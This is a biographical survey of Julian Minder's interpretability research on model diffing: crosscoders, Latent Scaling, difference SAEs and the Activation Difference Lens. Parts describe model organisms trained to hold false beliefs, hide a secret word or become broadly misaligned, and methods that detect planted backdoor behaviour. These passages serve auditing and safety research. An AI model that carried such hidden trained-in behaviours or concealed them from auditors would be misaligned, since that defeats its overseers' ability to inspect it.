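# Julian Minder: doctoral research at EPFL and interpretability work in the MATS program

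## From ETH Zurich to EPFL and MATS, and the first interpretability papers

Julian Minder is a doctoral researcher in computer science at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Minder works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Most of this work examines what changes inside a language model when developers train it further. Further training turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, but it can also introduce faults that worry safety researchers, such as a habit of flattering the user.

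On the social network Bluesky, Minder (2025) lists a master's at ETH Zurich, a doctorate at EPFL with Robert West, and a place in the winter 2025 cohort of MATS under Neel Nanda. EPFL's undated staff directory lists Minder as a doctoral assistant in West's group, DLAB. MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is an independent programme that pairs people early in their careers with established researchers for AI safety projects. Nanda works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithms that a neural network has learned. MATS was still supporting Minder in August 2026, the date of the latest evidence of Minder's position. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), from that month, gives Minder's affiliations as EPFL and MATS and acknowledges support from both MATS and a Swiss AI Initiative PhD Fellowship.

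### Model diffing and the work with Clément Dumas

A base model has learned only to continue text. Given "Where is Paris?", it may well continue with another quiz question, because lists of questions are common on the web. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. Chat-tuning is the broad kind of fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, so that it answers the question instead.

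A language model passes each token (a word or a piece of one) through a stack of layers, and at every layer it holds a vector of numbers for that token, called an activation. A real activation has thousands of numbers, but suppose the one at the question mark has only three, (2, 0, 1) in the base model and (2, 0, 4) in the chat-tuned one. Classical interpretability would try to explain all three numbers, while model diffing, the study of how a fine-tuned model differs from the model it came from, concentrates on the third. In real models the difference is spread across all the numbers, so subtracting one activation from the other does not explain it.

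In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue that the difference between a model before and after fine-tuning should be easier to understand than the whole model. Pretraining gives a model its general knowledge and mechanisms, while fine-tuning typically uses far less computation, so its effects should be limited in scope. This is more an assumption than a finding. They acknowledge that earlier studies had suggested but not established that fine-tuning mostly shifts and repurposes abilities the model already has, and Kocher and colleagues still presented the idea as a hypothesis in 2026. A small change can also be hard to find, particularly if it shows only in rare situations. Minder's interest in the subject predates the MATS winter, since the crosscoder paper's survey of earlier model diffing research includes a 2024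 work by Minder alone.

Clément Dumas, who collaborated on most of this research, also came to it through DLAB. In *About me*, Dumas (2024) describes himself as a master's student at ENS Paris-Saclay who had interned at the laboratory under West and Chris Wendler, and who by October 2024 was in the training phase of Nanda's MATS stream. That phase produced an early replication of the crosscoder, a dictionary of concepts learned from two models at once, which Anthropic had introduced that autumn. The MATS project *Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024) applied the crosscoder to layer 13 activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat-tuned version.

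The project also introduced a score called "base uselessness". For each dictionary entry, a training step finds the multiplier that makes the entry most helpful in reconstructing the base model's activations. The score is the negative logarithm of that multiplier. A high score means the entry is no use to the base model and may represent a concept that chat-tuning added. Entries scoring above 4 seemed very easy to interpret. A December 2024 post that Minder shared on Bluesky credits him and Dumas with an open release of such a crosscoder.

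The full crosscoder paper followed in April 2025, with a more careful version of the same test. Dumas and Minder developed all the ideas and experiments jointly, according to its contribution statement, and their names are in random order. The pair then turned to narrow fine-tuning in a paper whose co-authors include West and Nanda, and which ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel* page lists under ICLR 2026.

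### A knob between context and stored knowledge

Minder's November 2024 paper with Kevin Du and colleagues, *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, ends up close to a diffing study, though it wasn't designed as one. When a prompt contains a document, a model can follow the document or fall back on what it learned in training. Neither is always right. A summary of an opinion article should report the article's claims, while criticisms of it require knowledge from elsewhere. Earlier researchers had found parts of models that promote one answer or the other, and Minder's team looked for what switches between them.

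They built a task to reveal how a model switches between using the context and relying on its own knowledge. Each example combines a false context ("Paris is in England"), a question ("Where is Paris?") and an instruction either to use the context or to ignore it. The right answer is England in the first case and France in the second. The team measured pair accuracy, which counts an example only if the model gets both versions right, so a model that always copied the context would score zero. Most of the material came from BaseFakepedia, a dataset of machine-written paragraphs that contain false claims across 23 types of relation. After fine-tuning on the task, the chat-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2, all open models, scored between 85% and 95%.

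The team first looked for where the switch was located. They ran two prompts that differed only in the instruction, copied the outputs of the attention blocks (the parts of a model that move information between tokens) from one run into the other at the last token, and checked whether the answer flipped. The number of runs needed to test every subset of layers grows exponentially with the model's depth, so they wrote a search procedure for which it grows only linearly. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to flip the answer in either direction. Yet the context's answer had little probability anywhere in the model until after layer 24. Most likely, the earlier layers carry the instruction and later ones retrieve an answer that fits it.

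The next step was to narrow those layers down to a single direction. Let *h*ₜ be the activation after layer 16 at the last token of one prompt, and *h*ₛ the activation at the same place for its twin with the opposite instruction. For a vector *u* of length 1, the matrix *P* = *uu*ᵀ picks out the part of any activation that lies along *u*. The team replaced *h*ₜ with

(*I* − *P*)*h*ₜ + *P**h*ₛ

which leaves everything in the activation alone except its position along *u*, and takes that position from the twin. They froze the model and adjusted *u* until this swap made the model produce the twin's answer. Finally they dropped the twin altogether. They deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the position along *u* by hand: +6 to follow the context, −6 to follow stored knowledge. This is the knob of the title.

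On the fine-tuned Llama model the knob reached 83% pair accuracy, against 95% for the same model with written instructions. The more interesting test was to move the same direction, without retraining it, into relatives of that model:

- In the ordinary chat-tuned model, which had never trained on the task, the knob reached 73%, well above what written instructions achieved there.
- In the base model with ten worked examples in the prompt, it beat both the written instructions and the knob's own score on the fine-tuned model.
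- In the base model with no examples, it scored 0%. The authors put this down to the model's lack of training in following instructions.
- In a base model fine-tuned on the task, it did relatively little, perhaps because that model's weights had drifted furthest from those of the model where the team found the direction.

Gemma 2 and Mistral each turned out to have a direction of their own that transferred within its family in much the same way.

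The direction found after fine-tuning mostly works in models that never had that fine-tuning, so the training probably taught the model to set its activation along a direction that already existed. Another result also suggests this. Across versions of Llama 3.1, the further apart the two instructions pushed the activation along *u*, the better the model did on the task, with a correlation of 0.908.

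The knob works best when the model can copy the answer straight from the context, and less well when the context changes only one step of a calculation. The 12-point shortfall on the fine-tuned model suggests that setting one direction to a fixed value does not reproduce the full effect of the written instruction.

Du, Niklas Stoehr and Wendler began the project and proposed the task. Minder designed and ran the interpretability experiments, while Du coordinated the project and ran the training and the quantitative evaluations. ML Anthology's page *Minder, Julian* lists the paper under ICLR 2025.

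### When a successful intervention proves too little

The search for the knob assumed that the choice between context and memory lies along a straight line in the space of activations. Most research of this type makes the same assumption, usually without saying so. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (July 2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues asked what happens without this assumption.

Their subject is causal abstraction, a formal account of what it means for a network to carry out a given algorithm. Researchers write the algorithm as a diagram of variables, each computed from earlier ones. They then change the value of one variable, make the corresponding change inside the network, and compare the two outputs. If the outputs agree for all such changes, the network counts as implementing the algorithm.

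It is hard to find the part of a network that corresponds to a variable, because nothing inside the network labels it. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activation in new coordinates, some of which represent the variable. To test a map, they run the network on two inputs, rewrite both activations, copy the variable's coordinates from one to the other, convert the result back and run the rest of the network. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network then gives the algorithm's answer. The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains the map to increase this accuracy. It allows only linear maps, which in effect rotate the space. The knob paper built on this method.

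However, the definition of causal abstraction does not require linear maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible map is allowed, then under five assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task. Two of the assumptions matter most: different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, and for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it. Given both, a powerful enough map can in effect identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's answer, and supply the network with an activation that produces that answer. The map itself then carries out the algorithm, so the test reveals almost nothing about the network.

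The remaining assumptions are mild: the inputs can be listed one by one, the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables, and it solves the task. The paper shows that the first of the two main assumptions almost surely holds for transformers (the architecture behind most language models) before training, if one ignores rounding. The second can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

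The experiments test whether training can find such a map, since the proof shows only that one exists. The first used a small network that takes two pairs of vectors and judges whether the vectors are equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the match to two candidate algorithms weakened in the third layer. Earlier researchers had also observed this pattern, which seems to show where the network does its computation. With non-linear maps, however, the match was close to perfect at every layer, and even an untrained network with random weights gave over 80%. For another candidate algorithm, accuracy stayed near 50% whichever map was used. Further tests suggest that the non-linear map was too small for that algorithm.

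Minder ran the second set of experiments, on language models from the Pythia suite with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences that name two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then describe Kristi giving something to someone; the correct completion is "Juana". The algorithm under test has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, at every size. They also matched the algorithm, though less exactly, to the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task.

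The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. The most powerful map scored almost perfectly throughout training, and even before it began, so its score did not reflect when the model learned the task. The linear map's score rose roughly as the model's ability did.

These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves its task. But the paper also reports that accuracy fell to a low level when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data. The map had learned facts about particular names rather than a general way of reading the variable. This is reassuring in practice because it gives researchers an easy check that an over-powerful map is likely to fail.

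Changing an activation and seeing the predicted change in behaviour is not enough to show that the network itself computes with a given variable. The claim also depends on how flexible the map was and whether it works on unseen cases. Sutter and colleagues advise using a linear map when there is reason to think the model encodes the feature linearly, and otherwise making an explicit trade-off between the map's accuracy and its complexity. They acknowledge that they have no formal argument for preferring linear maps in general. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they can also do part of the task themselves. Denis Sutter led the project, derived the basic proof of the theorem and ran the small-network experiments, and Tiago Pimentel supervised. The paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2025.

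The authors list the knob paper among work that assumes linear encoding. It withstands their criticism better than most such work would, because its map had only one direction to adjust, which leaves little room for the map itself to introduce an algorithm, and that direction also worked on other datasets and in models that weren't used to find it. It remains open whether the models also encode the choice in some curved form that a straight line would miss. The crosscoder rests on the same assumption, since Minder and colleagues state that dictionaries of its kind treat concepts as linear parts of an activation.

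## Finding what chat-tuning adds with crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a model's activations into parts that people can interpret. It learns a long list of candidate concepts, called latents, each with a direction in the space of activations. For each activation, the encoder gives every latent a strength of zero or more, and the decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions, each multiplied by its latent's strength. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but forces most strengths to zero, so a given token might use 100 latents out of tens of thousands. Researchers work out what a latent stands for by reading the texts on which it is strongest.

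An SAE describes only one model. If one SAE is trained on a base model and another on its chat-tuned version, the entries in their two lists need not correspond. The crosscoder solves this by learning a single list for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it as preliminary work in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024).

Both models read the same text. At each token the encoder takes in the two activations together and gives each latent *j* one strength, *f*ⱼ, which the models share. Each model then has its own decoder, with a direction *b*ⱼ for the base model and *c*ⱼ for the chat model:

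base activation ≈ Σⱼ *f*ⱼ *b*ⱼ + constant

chat activation ≈ Σⱼ *f*ⱼ *c*ⱼ + constant

If the base model has no use for a concept, its direction *b*ⱼ should shrink towards zero length. The relative norm difference turns this into a score between 0 and 1, where ‖·‖ stands for length:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖*c*ⱼ‖ − ‖*b*ⱼ‖) / max(‖*c*ⱼ‖, ‖*b*ⱼ‖))

A latent whose two directions are equally long scores 0.5 and counts as shared. Minder and colleagues call a latent "chat-only" if it scores 0.9 or more, which means the base direction is at most a fifth as long as the chat direction. "Base-only" latents score 0.1 or less.

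When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, the latents' scores formed three clear clusters for base-only, shared and chat-only latents. Each model had between four and five thousand latents of its own. Most of these were not immediately interpretable, although they seemed to show what fine-tuning had added and removed.

### How the training penalty creates false chat-only latents

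Minder and Dumas traced much of the problem to the way the crosscoder enforces sparsity. The original version adds an L1 penalty to the reconstruction error, equal to a constant times

Σⱼ *f*ⱼ (‖*b*ⱼ‖ + ‖*c*ⱼ‖)

The two lengths are added separately to encourage latents to belong to one model only. This can also produce latents that appear to belong to one model even when the concept is present in both.

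One way this happens is complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent has strength 1, its concept contributes 3 units to the chat activation and 0.4 to the base activation, and the penalty adds 1 to the loss per unit of a direction's length. Representing the base model's 0.4 in full would add 0.4 to the loss. Leaving it out adds a squared error of only 0.16, and no length in between gives a lower loss. Training therefore sets the base direction to zero, and the latent gets the maximum score of 1 even though the base model also has the concept.

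The other way is latent decoupling. A concept that both models represent identically needs only one shared latent, with directions of length 1 in each model. The crosscoder can instead use two latents that fire together, one with lengths 1 and 0 and the other with 0 and 1. Both versions reconstruct the activations equally well and incur the same penalty of 2, so the loss doesn't favor the shared latent. If the concept appears on overlapping but different texts in the two models, the split version still needs only two latents, while a faithful description would need three, one shared and one exclusive to each model. In their own L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents that pointed in nearly the same direction.

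### Latent Scaling

To tell real chat-only latents from false ones, the team ignored the base direction that the crosscoder had learned and asked how much of the concept the base model's activations actually contain. Their method, Latent Scaling, replaces the "base uselessness" score of the 2024 MATS project. It takes a latent's chat direction *c* and finds the multiplier *β* that best fits the latent to a model's activations *h* over many tokens *x*ᵢ:

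*β* = the value that minimises Σᵢ ‖*β* *f*(*x*ᵢ) *c* − *h*(*x*ᵢ)‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem. If *c* has length 1, the answer is

*β* = Σᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ) (*c* · *h*(*x*ᵢ)) / Σᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ)²

where *c* · *h* is the size of the activation along the latent's direction. The calculation runs once on each model, and the ratio *ν* = *β*(base) / *β*(chat) compares the results. A ratio near 0 marks a concept specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 marks one that is equally present in both.

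Take a latent with strengths 2 and 1 on two tokens. Along its direction the base activations measure 1 and 0.5, and the chat activations measure 2 and 1. Then

*β*(base) = (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / (2² + 1²) = 0.5

*β*(chat) = (2 × 2 + 1 × 1) / (2² + 1²) = 1

The ratio is 0.5, so the concept is present in both models but half as strong in the base model. The latent could still look chat-only by relative norm difference if crosscoder training had shrunk its base direction.

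The same calculation can also show what went wrong. A crosscoder splits each activation into a part it rebuilds and an error. If the missing concept shows up in the base model's error, the cause is shrinkage. If it shows up in the rebuilt part, other latents are supplying it, which points to decoupling. The paper counts a latent as truly chat-specific if its ratio is below 0.2 for the error and 0.5 for the rebuilt part. The thresholds are above zero because directions in a model overlap, so even a new concept may correlate with an old one.

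### Replacing the penalty with a fixed budget

The remedy was a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues had devised for SAEs. It replaces the L1 penalty with a limit on how many latents can be active. In a batch of *n* inputs, it keeps only the *nk* latent strengths that are largest when weighted by the lengths of their directions, and sets the rest to zero. Training no longer directly rewards shrinking a base direction. It now discourages decoupling, because two latents that fire together take up two of the *nk* places where a shared latent would take one.

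Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat-tuned version. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. They labelled 3,176 latents chat-only in the L1 crosscoder and 134 in the BatchTopK crosscoder. They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models, counting a chat-only label as false if the latent's scaling ratio was above 0.6.

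| Models compared | Labelled new, L1 | False, L1 | Labelled new, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical fine-tune | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| A 1.5B reasoning model before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

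The last two rows are weaker evidence for BatchTopK than the paper suggests. It reports a false rate of 0% for them, but the crosscoder had labelled no latents as new, so no label could be false. On these more specialised fine-tunes, the norm-based label went from being mostly wrong to identifying no new latents. Latent Scaling did find 13 latents with ratios below 0.2 in the medical model, but none in the reasoning model.

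BatchTopK is also biased towards shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, takes priority over an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one. The team tried giving each model its own budget, which removes this bias. This produced more chat-only latents, but decoupling affected them more, and the number of truly chat-specific ones did not rise.

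### Do these latents make the chat model behave as it does?

A latent can be specific to the chat model and still have little influence on the model's output. To measure this influence, the team added the chat-model contributions of a chosen set of latents to the base model's activation at layer 13, then ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They compared the resulting predictions with those of the original chat model.

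The comparison used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For two sets of next-token probabilities *p* and *q*, it is

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σₜ *p*(*t*) log(*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*))

summed over every possible token *t*. It is zero when the two agree, and it grows when *p* favours tokens to which *q* gives little probability. Here *p* comes from the hybrid and *q* from the chat model. The gap to close is the divergence when the hybrid receives the base activation with nothing added.

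On 512 chat exchanges, replacing the base version of every latent with its chat version closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over tokens 2 through 10 of the response. The L1 crosscoder captured about as much of the behavioural difference as the BatchTopK one, so its problem was how it labelled latents.

To test the labels, the researchers took the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents and the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm difference, and split each set in half by that score. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens, while the bottom half closed only 6%. With L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes did worse. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead brought the top half close to BatchTopK's result, so the L1 set did contain useful latents among the false ones.

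A serious limitation is that the crosscoder captures the beginning of a reply much better than the rest. When the team inserted the chat model's reconstruction error instead of its reconstructed activation, the error closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction did over full responses, but much less over the first nine tokens.

### Refusals, false facts and the markers around a message

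Many of the BatchTopK chat-only latents have a meaning that readers can check with a few prompts. One responds to false statements by the user. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025), it activates with a strength of 48 on a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, and zero on the same sentence with Paris. Another latent distinguishes a question about the current gold price, which the model cannot know, from a question about what determines the price.

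Several latents concern refusal, and they respond to different things. One activates strongly on a request for bomb-making instructions but stays at zero for a hostile remark about French people. A second does the reverse. A third becomes active only after the model has refused.

The researchers also steered the chat model by adding a latent's direction to its activations as it processed the prompt "How do I make cheese?" With the latent for harmful requests, the reply began by declining to give instructions, on grounds of complexity and safety. With the latent for stereotypes, at five times the strength, it began with a warning about harmful generalisations. Both replies still went on to discuss cheese-making. This is good evidence that each latent influences the form of a refusal, though neither controls whether the model eventually helps.

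About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, which mark where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The team built a hybrid that used the chat model's activations at these tokens and the base model's everywhere else. It came as close to the chat model as adding the better half of the chat-specific latents did, or slightly closer. Much of what makes the model a chat model therefore seems to depend on these few tokens, although a sizeable part of the gap between the hybrid and the chat model remained.

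Minder ran most of the Latent Scaling experiments, and Dumas ran most of the causal ones. Caden Juang built the automated scoring of how interpretable the latents are. The paper appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025.

Its main experiments cover the middle layer of small models and reveal little about base-only and shared latents. In a side experiment that shows what studying one layer may miss, Dumas and colleagues gradually replaced the layers of the Gemma base model with chat-tuned ones and asked each mixture who had trained it. Early mixtures answered OpenAI. The correct answer, Google, appeared only after the replacement had reached layers 20 to 25.

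The crosscoder's most important limit is that it cannot distinguish a concept that chat-tuning created from an old one that the chat model now uses in new situations. Both can produce a latent with a long chat direction and no base direction. Of the 109 near-identical pairs in the L1 crosscoder, 60% fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the two models sometimes encode a concept the same way but use it differently. If fine-tuning mostly repurposes existing abilities, as many researchers suspect, such cases may be common, and calling them "chat-only" would be misleading.

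### A simpler dictionary, trained on the difference

By June 2025, Dumas and colleagues were asking whether they needed crosscoders. Because Latent Scaling works on any dictionary, they first applied it to an ordinary SAE trained on the chat model. They then trained an SAE on the chat model's activations minus the base model's, so that the dictionary would represent only the change between them. Both approaches found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder did, and the latents were easy to interpret.

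The difference SAE also did far better on the behavioural test. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the KL gap and its error closed 30%, while the crosscoder's reconstruction and error each closed about 60%. Using only latents with low scaling ratios, the difference SAE closed roughly 40% to 60% of the gap, and the crosscoder 10% to 20%.

The difference SAE probably did better because a crosscoder has to rebuild two complete activations and uses most of its capacity on what the models have in common. A larger number of chat-specific latents is a less likely explanation, because when the team trained a difference SAE with only 2,304 latents in total, compared with the crosscoder's 73,728, it still closed 82% of the gap.

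Other MATS scholars independently developed a similar method. *SAE on activation differences* (Aranguri, Drori and Nanda, 2025) trained a difference SAE on the same layer of the same Gemma models and looked for latents that explained tokens that the two models predicted differently. One latent suppressed the phrase "or concerns". A mixture of the two models ended an offer of help with that phrase in 42% of 1,000 samples, and steering with the latent cut this to 2%. The latent seems to be part of how chat-tuning removes a behaviour rather than adding one. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) also found, in a small test on a 360-million-parameter model, that a difference SAE isolated a planted behaviour where an L1 crosscoder almost entirely failed.

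Dumas and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether crosscoders should be the default method. Nobody has a complete list of what chat-tuning changed in Gemma, so they could not score the methods against one. They began building a toolkit to compare methods on models with known changes.

### Why crosscoders survived

Subtracting one model's activations from another's requires both sets of activations to have the same coordinates. A base model and its fine-tune largely meet this condition, but two models from different companies do not, and their activations may have different numbers of dimensions. A crosscoder can still compare them because it gives each model its own encoder weights and decoder. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) made this comparison for the first time. It adopted BatchTopK from Minder and colleagues and redesigned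 the dictionary to deal with the bias towards shared concepts.

Anthropic researchers had already studied that bias in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025). They showed that exclusive latents fire about ten times as often as shared ones, often on unrelated texts. They attributed this to competition for space. Because a shared latent helps with two models at once, an exclusive latent is learned only if it covers several things. When they set aside some latents as permanently shared, with a lower penalty, the exclusive latents became easier to interpret.

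Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides its dictionary before training into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. A latent reserved for A has a direction of exactly zero in B and receives no training signal from B's errors, so it cannot become shared. On artificial data with known concepts, the DFC recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade-off because, in a safety audit, missing a real difference is worse than checking a false one.

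The researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model. A latent exclusive to Qwen controlled alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Strengthening it produced propaganda about Tiananmen Square, while weakening it produced a more truthful answer. A latent exclusive to Llama promoted American exceptionalism. The standard crosscoder found only one broad, less exclusive version of the Qwen latent. In a second comparison, the researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a latent for refusing copyrighted material, which they had not known to look for. That is the strongest argument for the method, since tests written in advance cover only differences someone has thought of.

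However, most latents that the DFC marks as exclusive do not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and Anthropic warns in its account of the project that one comparison can turn up thousands of them. Some findings also depend on the training run. The broad Chinese latent appeared in all five runs, but the American one was missing from one.

The redesign also doesn't settle the doubts of June 2025, which were about comparing a model with its own fine-tune. In preliminary tests of that kind, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", similar latents that appear on both models' exclusive lists. Latent decoupling would produce much the same pattern. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compared 12 standard crosscoders with 36 DFCs and found the same reconstruction error. The DFCs' effects spilled over less into the other model, but the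 difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12). *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) also keeps the crosscoder for fine-tunes, but feeds the activation difference into the part of the dictionary reserved for what the models do not share.

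## How narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces

Researchers test diffing methods on model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a known unusual property. They usually make one by narrow fine-tuning, which means training on data about a single topic or behaviour. A good diffing method should identify the property they trained in.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this test is often far too easy. They ran a model and its fine-tuned version on random web text and averaged the difference between their activations over the first few tokens. That average was usually enough to reveal the subject of the fine-tuning. They call the method the Activation Difference Lens (ADL).

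The ICLR 2026 paper grew out of a post. Minder conceived and led the project, designed the method and ran the experiments. Stewart Slocum built the training pipeline for the false-fact models and trained them. Dumas gave strategic feedback and implemented some of the tests on misaligned models.

### How the Activation Difference Lens works

One of the organisms is a chat model that Slocum trained on 40,000 synthetic documents full of bad advice about cakes. They recommend baking at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, using butter straight from the freezer and adding a quarter cup of vanilla extract. ADL uses text unrelated to cakes to look for traces of this training.

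Both versions of the model process the same 10,000 pieces of web text. At each of the first five token positions *j*, the method takes the activation *h* at the middle layer of each model and averages the difference over all the texts *x*ᵢ:

*δ*ⱼ = (1 / 10,000) Σᵢ [*h*ⱼ(fine-tuned, *x*ᵢ) − *h*ⱼ(base, *x*ᵢ)]

Here "base" means the chat model before it was fine-tuned on the cake documents. Because the texts are unrelated, changes that depend on a particular text largely cancel out, leaving a shift that is present whatever the input. ADL interprets this shift in three ways.

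The simplest method is the Logit Lens. A language model's final step is to turn the last layer's activation into logits, the scores for each possible next token. The Logit Lens applies this step directly to *δ*ⱼ, as if it were a last-layer activation, and lists the highest-scoring tokens.

Patchscope usually gives clearer results, because it uses the model itself to translate the vector. The researchers give the fine-tuned model a short prompt that repeats each item after an arrow ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends with a question mark. At the question mark, they replace the model's middle-layer activation with a rescaled *δ*ⱼ. The repetition encourages the model to output a word for whatever that activation represents. To keep words from the prompt out of the results, the researchers used three different sets of examples and kept only tokens that ranked highly with all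 three. They also tried 30 scaling factors and used another language model to choose the one that gave the most coherent list. For the cake model, the difference at the first token produced "Cake", "Culinary" and "masterful".

The third way is steering. The researchers add *δ*ⱼ to the fine-tuned model's activations at every token while it answers 20 ordinary requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They use roughly the greatest strength at which the text stays coherent. The answers drift towards the subject and format of the fine-tuning data. To measure this, the researchers convert the steered answers and the training documents into vectors that represent their meaning, then compare them.

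In an early experiment, Minder and colleagues used the same vector, *δ*ⱼ, to steer the model that had never seen the cake documents. It wrote scientific-looking documents about baking, but without the false facts. This suggests that *δ*ⱼ carries the subject and style of the training data, while the false facts depend on other changes made by fine-tuning.

### The 33 model organisms

The team tested ADL on 33 organisms built from seven open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters.

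| Type | Number | What the fine-tuning does | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | 20 | Synthetic documents present a false account as true | Qwen3 1.7B and 32B, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B |
| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Harmful advice on one subject makes the model misbehave more widely | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B |
| Subliminal learning | 1 | Sequences of numbers give the model a love of cats | Qwen2.5 7B |
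| Taboo word | 6 | The model hints at a secret word without saying it | Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 9B |

The false accounts cover cake baking, a Kansas vote on abortion, approval of a drug for the nerve disease ALS, the chemistry of Roman concrete and a supposed habit among programmers. Other research groups made the last three types of organism, so the results do not depend only on Slocum's pipeline.

At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens from the activation difference between the two models were relevant to the fine-tuning. Either model's average activation alone gave far fewer relevant tokens. GPT-5 mini, which judged relevance, marked more tokens as relevant than two alternatives the team tried, but the difference outperformed the single-model averages with all three judges.

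The team found the trace beyond the first five tokens, as far as 128 tokens into a text, though later positions generally carried less information. The best position varied across models and organisms.

### Can an agent work out what the model learned?

Identifying a fine-tune from a list of suggestive words takes interpretation, so the team built an interpretability agent, a language model that uses ADL's output to work out what another model was trained on. The agent, based on GPT-5, receives the top tokens from Patchscope and the Logit Lens at all five positions, along with one steered and one unsteered answer to each of the 20 requests. It can also ask the original and fine-tuned models a limited number of questions. The team does not tell it what kinds of fine-tuning to expect. For comparison, a second agent receives the unsteered answers and can question the models, but gets no ADL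 results.

GPT-5 mini then grades the agent's conclusion from 1 to 5, using a separate rubric for each type of organism. For false facts, a 2 requires identifying only the rough topic, while a 4 requires stating about a quarter of the key facts in general terms or a tenth of them exactly. For the cat-loving model, mentioning animals earns a 2, and a 5 requires naming cats.

| Agent | Questions allowed | Organisms with a grade of at least 2 | At least 4 |
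|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without ADL | 50 | 39% | 1% |

These are averages over five runs per organism. The 91% figure mostly shows that the agent can find the subject of the training, since an answer can score a 2 without being precise. In the rubric's own example, "business strategy" is close enough for a model trained on documents about productivity at Mercedes. The 30% figure better indicates how often the agent recovered much of what the model had learned. Even so, an agent with ADL that asked no questions did far better than one that asked 50 without it.

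The agent identified the cat-loving model's preference from the ADL results alone, even though the training data consisted of number sequences. It had more trouble with emergent misalignment, identifying harmful training data or odd behaviour from those results alone in three of six cases. ADL was less necessary for the taboo models, since they openly reveal that they are playing a guessing game.

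The original post gave different figures, 97% and 60% for the agent with ADL and five questions, against 12% and 6% for the one without ADL. Those came from a single run with a weaker agent, GPT-5 Chat. Oddly, the weaker agent did better with ADL, and the exact percentages probably aren't very reliable. The evidence that ADL helps is stronger. In a statistical analysis of the later grades, access to ADL had the largest positive effect, while replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro made no clear difference. Three grading models also agreed closely.

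In a harder test, the researchers compared the narrow fine-tune with the original text predictor, from before any chat-tuning, instead of with the chat model. The difference therefore also included the effects of chat-tuning. The trace became weaker, but the agent's grades did not change significantly on five false-fact organisms in each of two models. The effects of about 20 million tokens of narrow training were still detectable among those of all the chat-tuning.

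### Why the trace is there

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting, in which a model learns a quirk of its training data that does not hold elsewhere. Every document in the cake dataset is about cakes, so a bias towards baking at every token slightly improves the model's predictions. The dataset has no text on other subjects, where the same bias would make predictions worse. The bias then persists when the model processes text about something else.

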